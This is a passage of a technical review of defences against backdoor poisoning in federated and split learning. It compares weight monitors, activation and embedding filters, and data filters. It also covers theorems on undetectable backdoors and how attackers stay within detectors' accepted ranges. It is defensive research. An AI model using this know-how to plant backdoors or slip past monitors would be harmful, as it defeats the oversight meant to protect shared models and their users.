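| Plain averaging | 99.8% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 99.8% | 56.2% | 80.3% |
| AlignIns | 98.7% | 42.2% | 82.1% |
| FLAME | 26.2% | 40.6% | 90.4% |
| FedMAST | 0.95% | 0% | 94.8% |

A working backdoor can fit inside the range that AlignIns accepts. FLAME accepted almost the same share of malicious updates, but the backdoor worked only about a quarter of the time. Both methods clip the updates they accept, but FLAME also adds noise, which may explain part of the difference. AlignIns may also have rejected more honest updates than FLAME, as it did under other attacks. That would have given the malicious updates a larger share of the average.

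FedMAST's own result is harder to generalise because this attacker hid less whenever hiding weakened the backdoor too much. Subramanian and colleagues have therefore shown that FedMAST stops a strong backdoor of this kind, but not that it would stop a weaker one that builds up slowly. The attack was also conspicuous because main-task accuracy was nine points lower with plain averaging than with FedMAST, a loss that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would avoid.

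Subramanian and colleagues left out attackers who keep changing identity and attackers who optimise directly against the detector's running spectral scores. In SafeSplit's tests, each penalty applied to a single turn, and no attacker planned across many turns. A detector's developers also have little reason to keep improving an attack after their detector has stopped it. The attack that defeated FLDetector came from outside researchers, Khan and colleagues.

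### Small steps in the same direction

Suppose that honest clients' changes to one weight vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that nothing in their data pulls the weight back if it drifts. Two of ten clients are malicious, and each adds 0.05 to its change every round. This is half a standard deviation, which no sensible test would flag. But it shifts the average change by 0.01 per round, which moves the weight by 1.0 over 100 rounds, while random variation alone would typically move it by about 0.3.

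A server that averaged each client's changes over those 100 rounds would find the attackers easily. Their averages would be about 0.05, while honest clients' averages would typically be within about 0.01 of zero.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that a fixed share $\delta$ of the clients is malicious and that these clients know everything the honest ones compute. Honest clients all have the same kind of data, and their gradients equal the true gradient plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The theorem covers every permutation-invariant rule, meaning one whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' names in each round. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the expected error after $t$ rounds is

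$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^*) \geq \Omega\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $x^*$ is its lowest point, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around it. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a fixed multiple of". Training for longer doesn't remove this error. The proof holds only if $\delta n \geq 4(1+\log t)$, which for 200 rounds means more than 25 malicious clients.

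Krum, the coordinate median and the trimmed mean are permutation-invariant. By the same definition, so are FLAME, FreqFed and AlignIns, which use only the current updates and the shared model. Adding a historical baseline doesn't change this if the server doesn't track which client sent each update. FedMAST's three voting scores compare updates with each other and with a pooled record, so a detector that used only those scores would be permutation-invariant. FedMAST's spectral drift score, the one that caught LGA, tracks each client individually.

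Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, momentum averages roughly the last ten gradients and cuts the variance of honest clients' noise by a factor of about ten. A constant bias doesn't shrink, so it stands out more. They prove that training converges despite the attackers when momentum is combined with a suitable robust rule. In their CIFAR-10 tests with 25 clients, momentum generally improved every rule they tried.

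The remedy works only if the same clients remain malicious. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which would also address returning attackers, a case missing from FedMAST's tests. Registration doesn't help if an attacker takes over different registered devices at different times. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) covers the case where the set of malicious clients changes, and points out that history can then be misleading, because a client that has become honest still carries the effects of its earlier behaviour. Its method keeps the history short, with an average length that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

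The theorem rules out any general guarantee for a server that checks each round without using information from earlier rounds. It doesn't prove that a backdoor can evade such a server, because it concerns error in the overall loss on a specially constructed problem. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate issue.

### Unusual but honest

Even a server with perfect memory can't tell a malicious client from an honest one with very different data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) considers a server that receives one update unlike all the others. The sender may be an attacker or a client with rare, valuable data, and the server can't tell which.

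Suppose ten clinics are training a single weight. Nine have data for which the best value is 0, and the tenth behaves as if its best value were 1. If the tenth is honest, the best weight for all ten is the average of their best values, 0.1. If it is lying, the best weight for the honest nine is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, no matter how many rounds it waits. Its safest choice is 0.05, which is wrong by 0.05 either way.

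The general result uses a number $\zeta^2$ that limits how much honest clients differ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \leq \zeta^2$$

Here $\nabla f_i$ is honest client $i$'s gradient and $\nabla f$ is the average over honest clients. For any training algorithm, there are smooth, bowl-shaped loss functions on which the error is at least $\Omega(\delta\zeta^2/\mu)$. More data from the same clients or more training rounds can't reduce it below that level. If the server accepts the unusual clinic's update, it must also accept an identical update from an attacker.

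The error in this theorem is measured on honest clients' data, where a backdoor adds almost no error. A backdoor could therefore fit within the unavoidable error, but that doesn't mean an attacker can insert one.

A normal update can also do harm. In one of Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, 5 of 25 clients sent exact copies of an honest client's update. With Krum, which looks for the most typical update, accuracy was 90% when the MNIST data was divided evenly among clients but 37% when it was divided unevenly, because the copies made one client's data look typical. Plain averaging reached 93% on the uneven data. The copies contained no backdoor, but they show that attackers can exploit a rule like Krum without sending an abnormal update.

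The paper's remedy, bucketing, puts clients into random groups of $s$ and averages each group before applying a robust rule. This reduces the variation by a factor of $s$, and with pairs it raised Krum's accuracy in the same test from 37% to 53%. *Fixing by Mixing* argues that the reduction holds only on average, so in some rounds the grouping may not help at all. Grouping can also raise the share of malicious inputs. If 4 of 20 clients are malicious and each ends up in a different pair, they affect 4 of 10 pairs, or 40% of the inputs instead of 20%. A monitor that inspected only the group averages also couldn't check individual clients.

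The lower bound disappears if honest clients agree more and more as training approaches its goal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \leq B^2\,\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

This condition requires a network large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach an optimum if $B^2$ is small enough for the given share of attackers, but the network at that optimum may contain a backdoor. Honest clients have no triggered examples, so a backdoored network can fit their data as well as a clean one, and every honest client's gradient can be zero. The guarantee is therefore useful against attackers who want to damage the model, but not against attackers who want it to work well on all inputs except those with the trigger.

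### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer, such as a bank, who pays an untrusted company to train a model. The company returns a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ gives almost the same results for $\tilde{h}$ as for an honestly trained model $h$:

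$$\bigl|\Pr[D(h)=1] - \Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1]\bigr| \leq \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the security parameter $\lambda$, roughly the length of the key, increases. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in two settings:

- The customer can only query the model. A backdoor is then possible for any training method, provided that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, and only the holder of the key can produce one.
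- The customer can read every weight and the training data. The proof covers certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. The company tampers with the random numbers and then trains honestly. The main version assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

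Neither result gives a federated client the same power. The signature-based proof doesn't hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. A client would also have to install that check through its updates, and the proof doesn't guarantee that those updates would look honest. In the other construction, the tampering happens before training starts, so a monitor that watches updates would find nothing wrong. But in federated learning the server normally chooses the starting weights, so a client can't tamper with them. If participants don't trust the server, they can jointly generate the random numbers for those weights, a safeguard that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest.

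They also prove that anyone who controls a network's design can convert it into a slightly larger network that gives the same answers and doesn't change under further training. A customer therefore can't rely on extra training to remove a backdoor. Federated clients usually can't change the design, but a server that starts from somebody else's pretrained model has the same problem as the customer.

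Monitoring training provides evidence that this customer lacks, because two networks with indistinguishable final weights can have very different training histories. Whether that evidence is enough to detect a backdoor remains an open question. These theorems don't settle whether a client confined to normal-looking updates can plant a cryptographically hidden backdoor in a deep network.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who act only through poisoned labels can't make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to reconstruct. If training on labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models using secret rules. With a learnable rule and 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86–94%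 accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed near chance, at about 50%.

This is of little direct help to a federated server, which usually has no triggered examples. Reconstructing a trigger is also a different task from recognising a malicious update. And a malicious client can alter its weights directly instead of only poisoning labels, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

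The backdoor proof assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard to solve, and as far as is publicly known, that assumption still held in early December 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results found by an internal Claude model. One gives a faster quantum attack on structured lattices, which underlie several new encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its other results strengthen their foundations. The new attack therefore doesn't undermine the backdoor proof. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that three of the four papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

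Anthropic and OpenAI have found other cryptographic weaknesses that they haven't published, so some uncertainty remains. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that these weaknesses are separate from the lattice papers and that, as of 5 December, there was no public record of a practical break of any encryption in use. Breaking the lattice assumption would help defenders, because the same algorithm could expose the backdoor.

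### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that is impossible to detect may still be possible to remove. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their method wraps the model in a procedure that never runs it directly on the attacker's chosen input.

They illustrate the idea with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the wrapper picks a random number $u$ and computes

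$$P\bigl(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\bigr)$$

For $5 + 9$ modulo 100 with $u = 37$, the program computes $5 + 37 = 42$ and $9 - 37 = 72$, and then $42 + 72 = 14$. Each call has a 15% chance of error, so all three calls are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error very small. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to $5 + 9$ gains almost nothing, because the wrapper almost never makes that call.

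Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers, looks similar but is weaker. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposed it as a partial defence against triggers that change the input by less than a known amount. According to the 2024 paper, an attacker can corrupt the model's answers in the whole neighbourhood of an input, so that averaging them still gives the wrong answer. The 2024 paper's method instead queries the model on random inputs from the whole distribution, most of which the attacker must leave intact to keep the model accurate.

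This method needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about who planted the backdoor or how. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works, but their proof covers only tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one that a few simple patterns largely determine, such as a shallow decision tree. Recognising a car in a photograph has no known structure of this kind, so the method can't yet replace a monitor for the image classifiers used in most federated and split-learning tests.

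## How do weight monitors compare with detectors that read activations or data?

A backdoor that is hard to find in the weights may still be detectable when the network processes an input, or in the training examples that created it. Some detectors therefore run the clients' models and examine the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Others check the data before a client trains on it.

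The distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently two networks behave, and reading activations avoids this weakness of weight monitoring. But weight monitors have the advantage that the backdoor is always in the weights. It changes the network's answers only when the trigger is present, and the defender rarely has the trigger, so a detector that runs a model on clean inputs depends on the backdoor's side effects.

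### Ten clean examples on the server

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *FLARE*, look for such side effects in the last hidden layer, just before the output. Their server holds ten clean examples and handles each round as follows:

1. It runs every client's model on the ten examples and records the last hidden layer's activations, which gives ten vectors per model.
2. It measures how differently these vectors are distributed for every two models.
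3. For each model, it finds the half of the clients whose activations are most similar.
4. It counts how many other models have client $i$ in their nearest half. Call this number $c_i$.
5. It averages the updates, giving client $i$ the weight $S_i = e^{c_i} / \sum_k e^{c_k}$.

The measure in the second step is the maximum mean discrepancy. If $R_i$ is the set of vectors from model $i$, and $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between vectors from two sets, then it is essentially

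$$\text{MMD}(R_i, R_j) = \bar{k}(R_i, R_i) + \bar{k}(R_j, R_j) - 2\,\bar{k}(R_i, R_j)$$

If the average similarity is 0.8 both within each set and between the sets, the result is zero. If the similarity between the sets is 0.5 instead, the result is 0.6.

Counting neighbours limits how much attackers can help each other. Several malicious models with almost identical activations would have a low average distance, but if they are a minority, they get only a few votes from each other. With four attackers among ten clients, each attacker gets at most three votes from the other attackers. If the honest models resemble each other most, each gets five votes from the other honest models and counts at least seven times as much as an attacker.

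The exponential also heavily penalizes honest clients that receive few votes. A client with eight votes counts 55 times as much as one with four, so a clinic with unusual patients could lose almost all its influence without the server ever formally rejecting it. A false positive rate would not reflect that loss.

Wang and colleagues prove that if two models have the same final layer, their outputs for an input can differ only if their last hidden activations differ too. This applies to triggered inputs, where a backdoored model's output differs from an honest one's. On a clean input, a good backdoored model gives the same answer as an honest one, so the theorem doesn't imply that their activations differ. The evidence that they usually do comes from experiments on clothing photographs, CIFAR-10 and images of tumour tissue, in which the malicious models' activations were visibly separate from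 the honest models' activations.

Those tests used ten clean examples, all from one class, far fewer than FLTrust's default of 100. But the clients' data were evenly divided. *PenTiDef* (2026) describes a related method, FedCC, which compares each client's representations with the shared model's and needs no clean dataset. The paper warns that such representations may be unstable when data are uneven.

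### Clients that inspect each other's models

Ten examples reveal little of what a model has learned. The clients have far more data, and *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024) uses it to check the models. Each validating client receives the round's models and runs its own examples through them. It compares the outputs of the hidden layers and repeatedly removes the models that differ significantly from the rest. The server then clusters the validators' verdicts so that a few dishonest validators can't decide the result. It leaves the models judged malicious out of the average.

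The argument for reading many layers is that an attacker can keep the final answers on clean inputs normal, but must change some neurons deeper in the network to make the backdoor work. Hiding those changes in every layer should weaken the backdoor. Weight monitors that take several measurements rely on the same kind of trade-off, which is not a proof in either case.

Sharing one hospital's model with another is a privacy risk because a model can leak information about its training data. CrowdGuard therefore runs the inspection in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware also lets others verify which program is running, but not whether the validator's examples are genuine. This is one reason CrowdGuard still depends on fewer than half the clients being malicious, both in each round and overall.

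Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard caught every malicious model and rejected no honest one in a wide range of tests, including some with uneven data. A client took 29.5 seconds on average to inspect 20 models. Network traffic may be a bigger obstacle than inspection time. Every validator would have to receive all 20 models in every round, about 900 megabytes for ResNet-18 at four bytes per weight, which hospitals could manage but phones could not.

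### Filtering embeddings

In split learning, the server already receives activations, because clients send it embeddings throughout training. A filter can discard a suspicious embedding before the server's layers learn from it.

SecureSplit, the filter that Dou and colleagues built for vertical split learning, works on all the training examples together:

1. The server joins the clients' embeddings for each example into one vector.
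2. It compresses each vector to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. It expands the two numbers into a long vector again with a polynomial transformation, which exaggerates some of the differences.
4. It takes the median of each coordinate as the centre and finds the smallest radius, $R$, that encloses half of the examples.
5. It enlarges the radius, keeps every example inside it and trains on those.

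The enlarged radius is

$$R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right) R$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed vectors and $\alpha$ is 1.5 by default. A variance of 0.5 enlarges the radius by 50%, and a variance of 3.5 by 20%. The idea is that poisoned examples raise the variance and so make the filter stricter. Honest but varied data would do the same.

The main tests had four clients, one of them malicious, and 1% of the embeddings were poisoned. Across five attacks and four image datasets, attacks succeeded 43–94% of the time without a defence and 2–9% with SecureSplit. One of the five attackers knew the filter and searched for the strongest trigger that would pass it. That attack succeeded at most 8% of the time, or 14% in a harder test on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients out of eight. The attacker adjusted only the trigger's strength, so these results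 are little evidence of how well SecureSplit would stop an attacker who looks for a different kind of trigger.

The two transformations seem essential, because attack success on CIFAR-10 was 57–70% when Dou and colleagues applied the same filter to the original embeddings. It is less clear why the expansion helps. A function of two numbers can't recover detail that those numbers don't contain, although Dou and colleagues describe the expansion as restoring detail lost in compression. The single centre may also be a problem, because honest embeddings of cars, birds and ships form separate groups, and a group far from the centre could fall outside the radius.

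*ProtoGuard-SL*, another 2026 filter for vertical split learning, avoids a common centre by using the labels, which the server owns. For each class $c$, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the embeddings as a prototype, $p_c$. It then describes each embedding, $E_k$, by its cosine similarity to every prototype:

$$v_k = \bigl[\cos(E_k, p_1), \dots, \cos(E_k, p_C)\bigr]$$

The score $s_k$ is the distance between $v_k$ and the median of these lists for the same class. Suppose there are three classes and the median similarities for birds are 0.88, 0.28 and 0.12. A bird with similarities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10 gets a score of 0.03. An example labelled as a bird with similarities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.70 gets 0.64, because it also resembles the third class.

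The filter ranks the scores within each class. If $S_c$ is the set of scores for class $c$, an example's rank is

$$p_k = \frac{\bigl|\{s \in S_c : s \geq s_k\}\bigr| + 1}{|S_c| + 1}$$

and the server keeps the example if $p_k$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. The default threshold is 0.5. It follows from the formula that the server discards about half of every class, whether or not there is an attack. If 5% of the examples are poisoned and the filter catches them all, it must also throw away about 47% of the clean ones. SafeSplit's ranking rule has the same fault.

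*ProtoGuard-SL* reports attack success of 3–8% on two image datasets and one of bank customers, compared with 89–95% without a defence. The tests again had four clients with one malicious. But the results for other thresholds on CIFAR-10 suggest that the scores separate the two kinds of example less cleanly than this implies:

| Threshold | Share of each class discarded | Attack success, three attacks | Main-task accuracy |
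|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 30% | 46–69% | 74–82% |
| 0.5 | about 50% | 3–6% | 83–85% |
| 0.7 | about 70% | 4–7% | 82–83% |
| 0.9 | about 90% | 3–9% | 52–57% |

Only 5% of the embeddings were poisoned, so discarding the most unusual 30% would have removed them all if the scores had worked well, but the attacks still succeeded about half the time or more. Many poisoned examples must have looked fairly typical of their class, and the default threshold seems to work because it discards so much.

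Both papers also report about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fully connected networks, which is unusually high for such networks on that dataset. Another group should reproduce the results before an operator relies on them.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct defence is to remove the poisoned examples before training. A federated server can't do this because federated learning is designed to keep the examples from it. Clients could send substitutes such as each example's gradient, but these may reveal the data too. *ProtegoFed* cites earlier work showing that a gradient can be enough to reconstruct the example it was computed from. A split-learning server doesn't have the inputs either. The filter therefore has to run on the client, where a dishonest client could switch it off.

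*FL-PBM*, published in March 2026, answers this with trusted hardware. The filter runs in a protected area of the client's processor, and it works through the images one label at a time:

1. It adds a harmless mark to every image to create a common reference.
2. It describes the images by the few directions in which their pixels vary most, a method called principal component analysis.
3. It divides the images into two groups and treats the larger one as clean. It accepts the division only if the groups are very well separated.
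4. It removes the smaller group from the training data and the harmless mark from the rest.
5. It works out which pixels the removed images have in common, and blurs those pixels in the remaining images that most resemble the removed ones.

The test for separation uses the silhouette score, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is an image's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other. The average score must exceed 0.9, so an image must typically be more than ten times as far from the other group as from its own. This high threshold protects clean data, but a less obvious trigger might never separate the groups that far.

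The tests used a small translucent triangle in the corner of traffic-sign images. This suits the method well, because a patch that is always in the same place makes the same pixels vary together. Images of cars in front of striped walls share no fixed pixels. The filter would also keep the poisoned group instead of the clean one if more than half of a client's images with a given label were poisoned.

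Trusted hardware can guarantee that the filter ran, but if training happens outside the protected area, a malicious client could train on other data or edit the weights afterwards. A weight monitor could still examine the resulting update.

ProtegoFed, also from March 2026, is for honest clients that hold poisoned text without knowing it. They want to find it, so there is no need to force them to run the filter. They fine-tune a language model together by training LoRA adapters. Before the first round:

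1. Each client computes a separate gradient for every example, using only one small part of the adapter in the last layer (16,384 numbers in the main model).
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform to these gradients, compresses the results to two dimensions and clusters them.
3. It sends the server the centre of its largest cluster, expressed in the original 16,384 numbers.
4. The server clusters the clients' centres and sends back the centre of the largest group.
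5. Each client adds that centre to its own data as if it were another example, clusters again, and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the centre.

A few false labels hardly change a client's update, but a client that examines each example's gradient separately can spot them however few there are, as long as it has enough examples to form clusters.

The exchange with the server helps clients whose own data are mostly poisoned. In one test, 40% of the clients had 10% poisoned data. The rest had 70% and were split into two equal groups with different triggers and target outputs. The filter found 11% of the poisoned examples without the exchange and 99% with it. The exchange worked because the clean centres still formed the largest group. The method fails if most data on all clients are poisoned.

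*ProtegoFed*'s main tests used 25 clients, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of each client's examples poisoned. The filter found 92–100% of the poisoned examples, and attack success was zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. When the data were clean, the filter reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The filter made more mistakes when poisoning was very uneven. On one dataset it found 98% of the poisoned examples, but judging by the other published score, only about half of the examples it removed were poisoned. It found only 62% of the poisoned examples when the attacker knew the method, but that test is inconclusive because the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence.

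### Weights and activations together

DeepSight, which Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2022, reads both the weights and the behaviour of each client's model. It needs no real examples, because the server runs the models on random inputs. The inputs mean nothing, but the answers reveal which labels a client has been training on. For each class $c$, the server compares client $i$'s output with the shared model's on $M$ random inputs:

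$$D_{i,c} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p_i(c \mid x_m)}{p(c \mid x_m)}$$

If the shared model typically gives "bird" a probability of 0.10 on noise and a client's model gives it 0.15, the ratio is 1.5, which suggests that the client trained on many examples labelled "bird". DeepSight also measures how much the client changed the weights of each output neuron, and compares the output layer's biases between clients. Models with similar measurements were probably trained on similar data, so the server clusters them and judges each cluster as a whole. It then clips the remaining updates.

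DeepSight treats a model as suspicious if its changes are concentrated in a few output neurons, because it assumes that attackers train on less varied data than honest clients. An attacker with varied data could therefore escape detection, and an honest client whose data covers only two classes could be mistaken for an attacker. This may help explain why DeepSight caught far more attackers on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10 in the BackFed benchmark.

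Another combination works after training. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start with the difference between a fine-tuned language model's weights and those of the original. They split this difference into the simple patterns behind its singular values:

$$\Delta W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the strength of a pattern, $v_j$ is the input direction it responds to, and $u_j$ is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output. For an input $x$, the strongest pattern adds $\sigma_1 (v_1 \cdot x)\, u_1$ to the output. If $\sigma_1 = 3$ and $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the pattern adds $3u_1$ for the input (0.6, 0.8) and nothing for the input (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to $v_1$.

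A backdoor added by fine-tuning should appear among the strongest directions of weight change and stay inactive until the trigger arrives. The monitor therefore tracks activations along these directions while people use the model, and flags an input if its activations align unusually strongly with them. Zhong and Raghunathan report that this stopped up to 100% of attacks in which a secret trigger switches off a model's safety training, with fewer than 1.2% false alarms.

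With this method, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, because the weights show where to look and the attacker supplies the trigger by using it. But by then the backdoor is already in the model, and the monitor can't identify which client planted it. The method also suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch, where the strongest patterns would mostly reflect ordinary learning.

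### Tests on the same attack

Four of these papers each tested its own detector and some weight-based methods against the same attacks. The table gives attack success, averaged over the tests in each row except for the traffic signs. RDFL compares clients' weights by cosine distance, removes suspicious models, and then clips and adds noise.

| Test | No defence | Weight-based methods | Activation or data filter |
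|---|---|---|---|
| Two attacks on three image datasets, federated | 47% | Krum 89%, coordinate median 62%, FLTrust 14% | FLARE 0% |
| SafeSplit's attack on four image datasets, U-shaped | 86% | Multi-Krum on embeddings 41%, SafeSplit 24% | SecureSplit 6% |
| Traffic signs with a triangle, federated | often 90–100% | RDFL 29–80% | FL-PBM mostly 0–5% |
| Poisoned text at honest clients, 16 tests | 89% | FreqFed 83%, Krum 81%, coordinate median 77% | ProtegoFed 0% |

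The second row includes Multi-Krum because its rule comes from weight monitoring, although it filtered embeddings in that test. In every comparison, the newer method did better, but its developers ran the tests, which were not equally hard for both methods.

In FLARE's tests, one client in ten was malicious and kept its weights close to the honest ones. The attacks were designed to get past Krum and the coordinate median, which explains why Krum did worse than no defence. They were not designed to hide the activations, which FLARE reads, so the tests favoured FLARE over the weight-based methods. Almost all the attack success rates are multiples of one in 60, which suggests about 20 triggered images in each of three runs. No successes in 60 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

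The comparison with SafeSplit is the most relevant to split learning and the hardest to interpret. Dou and colleagues used SafeSplit's set-up and attack. Attack success was 32% with SafeSplit and 4% with SecureSplit on CIFAR-10, and 23% and 5% on MNIST. But the SafeSplit paper reported less than 1% on both datasets. Dou and colleagues may have tested a different version of SafeSplit, since the descriptions of its rotational score conflict.

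Clients compute the loss in U-shaped split learning, so a malicious client could also send ordinary embeddings and then return gradients based on a false label. The filter would pass the embeddings, but the gradients would still change the backbone in the direction the attacker wanted, and a weight monitor might detect that change.

In the traffic-sign tests, RDFL sometimes greatly reduced the model's accuracy. With uneven data and a single trigger, its main-task accuracy was about 32% after 100 rounds, compared with about 90% for plain averaging. Clients there had only three to six classes each, so RDFL may have been rejecting honest clients because they differed from the others. These figures are approximate, and *FL-PBM* reports RDFL's results inconsistently. Its conclusion gives RDFL's attack success rate as 29–80%, but its account of one test gives about 20%.

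In ProtegoFed's comparison, every client had the same share of poisoned data, so Krum and FreqFed had no malicious minority to find.

A further test in *ProtegoFed* shows why a system might need both kinds of defence. It included malicious clients that skipped the filter and sent the server misleading centres. With 40% of clients malicious, the filter still found more than 99% of the poisoned examples on honest clients, but the backdoor succeeded about 40% of the time because the malicious updates got through. Adding FreqFed, which had almost no effect by itself, reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero, because the malicious updates were unusual again once the honest clients had cleaned their data.

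No published comparison tests all three families against the same attack. FedMAST came out after these papers, and its tests included no detector that reads activations or data. Scores from different papers can't be used to rank the detectors either, because the papers set up their attacks differently. SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL both report 6% attack success against the VILLAIN attack on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 76% of the time in one paper and 92% in the other. One poisoned 1% of the embeddings with a strong trigger, and the other poisoned 5% with a weaker one. Both papers also tested VFLIP, another defence, which left attack success at 17% in the first set-up and 35% in the second.

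### What each family needs

Weight monitors require the least from clients. The server already receives their updates or holds the backbone, so clients don't need extra software or special hardware. FLARE's only additional requirements are ten clean examples and a quick run of each model. CrowdGuard requires much more, because every validator needs trusted hardware and time to inspect other clients' models. Embedding filters are convenient in split learning but can't be used in ordinary federated learning, where clients send no embeddings.

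How much a defense affects privacy depends on what it reads. A weight monitor and FLARE both need each client's separate model, so neither exposes more than the other. Embedding filters use information that split learning already reveals. Data filters reveal the least to the server because the examples stay with the clients. ProtegoFed's clients send only an average of many gradients, though an average over a very small cluster could still reveal something about the examples in it.

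The families also differ in when they act and how much legitimate work they discard. ProtegoFed runs once, before training. In the paper's tests, it took about 13 seconds, around 1% of the training time, and training then went faster because there was less data. An embedding filter acts before the server learns from an example, but it must run throughout training. A weight monitor acts after a client has finished training, and if it flags the client, the client's whole contribution is discarded, including what came from clean examples. SafeSplit may also discard the work of honest clients who trained later. A filter that removes single examples discards less of each client's work, although it may keep removing the same rare cases.

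All of these methods need an honest majority, but the majority is of different things. FLARE, CrowdGuard and most weight monitors need most clients to be honest. SecureSplit needs most training examples to be clean, and ProtoGuard-SL needs most examples within each class to be clean, since a median is reliable only if fewer than half of the values are false. FL-PBM needs clean images to outnumber poisoned ones for each label, but it could work with mostly malicious clients if their hardware were secure and they could not bypass the filter. ProtegoFed needs the largest group of centres to come from clean data.

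| | Weights | Activations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender must hold | Each client's update, or the server's part of the network, plus a baseline | Each client's model and some inputs, or the embeddings | The examples themselves, through honest clients or trusted hardware |
| Privacy | The server reads separate updates | Separate models or embeddings; CrowdGuard protects models with hardware | Examples stay with the client |
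| When it acts | After a client's training | After a client's training, or before the server learns from an embedding | Before training |
| Main cost | Comparing or storing large sets of weights; lost honest updates | Small for FLARE, large for CrowdGuard; repeated filtering of embeddings | A short check on each client; trusted hardware if clients may be dishonest |
| What must be mostly honest | Usually the clients in a round | Clients, or training examples | Examples with each label, or the largest group of clients' data |
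| What it is likely to miss | Poison spread across honest clients; updates within the normal range | Backdoors that leave clean activations normal; false gradients behind ordinary embeddings | Clients that bypass the filter or alter their weights directly |

Weight monitoring is the best choice when the clients may be hostile and the server can't control what happens on their machines. For example, 100 companies might train an image classifier together on their own computers, with a server that receives every update but has no clean dataset. A malicious company can ignore any filter installed on its machines, but it has to send an update to influence the model.

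An activation detector is the better choice when a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory hold different information about the same patients. The server can't trace a change in its weights to either institution, but it receives an embedding for every patient and can leave out suspicious embeddings.

Data filtering is best when several honest firms fine-tune a language model on customer conversations or text from the web. If the same poisoned text has reached all of them, their updates will be similar, and only checking individual examples is likely to find it.

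## Does weight monitoring work with hidden updates, without a server, or on language models?

Most of the detectors described so far run on a server that receives every client's update, and most of their tests used small image classifiers. The data available to a monitor is different in other settings. Some systems hide individual clients' updates from the server, and others have no server. Clients that train a large language model together usually send only a small set of added weights.

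### Masks that cancel in the sum

An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so many federated systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum. In the usual method, every two clients agree on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose A, B and C are changing a single weight, and C is malicious:

| Client | True change | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Sent to the server |
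|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +17 | +5 | | 24 |
| B | 3 | −17 | | +30 | 16 |
| C | 40 | | −5 | −30 | 5 |
| Sum | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

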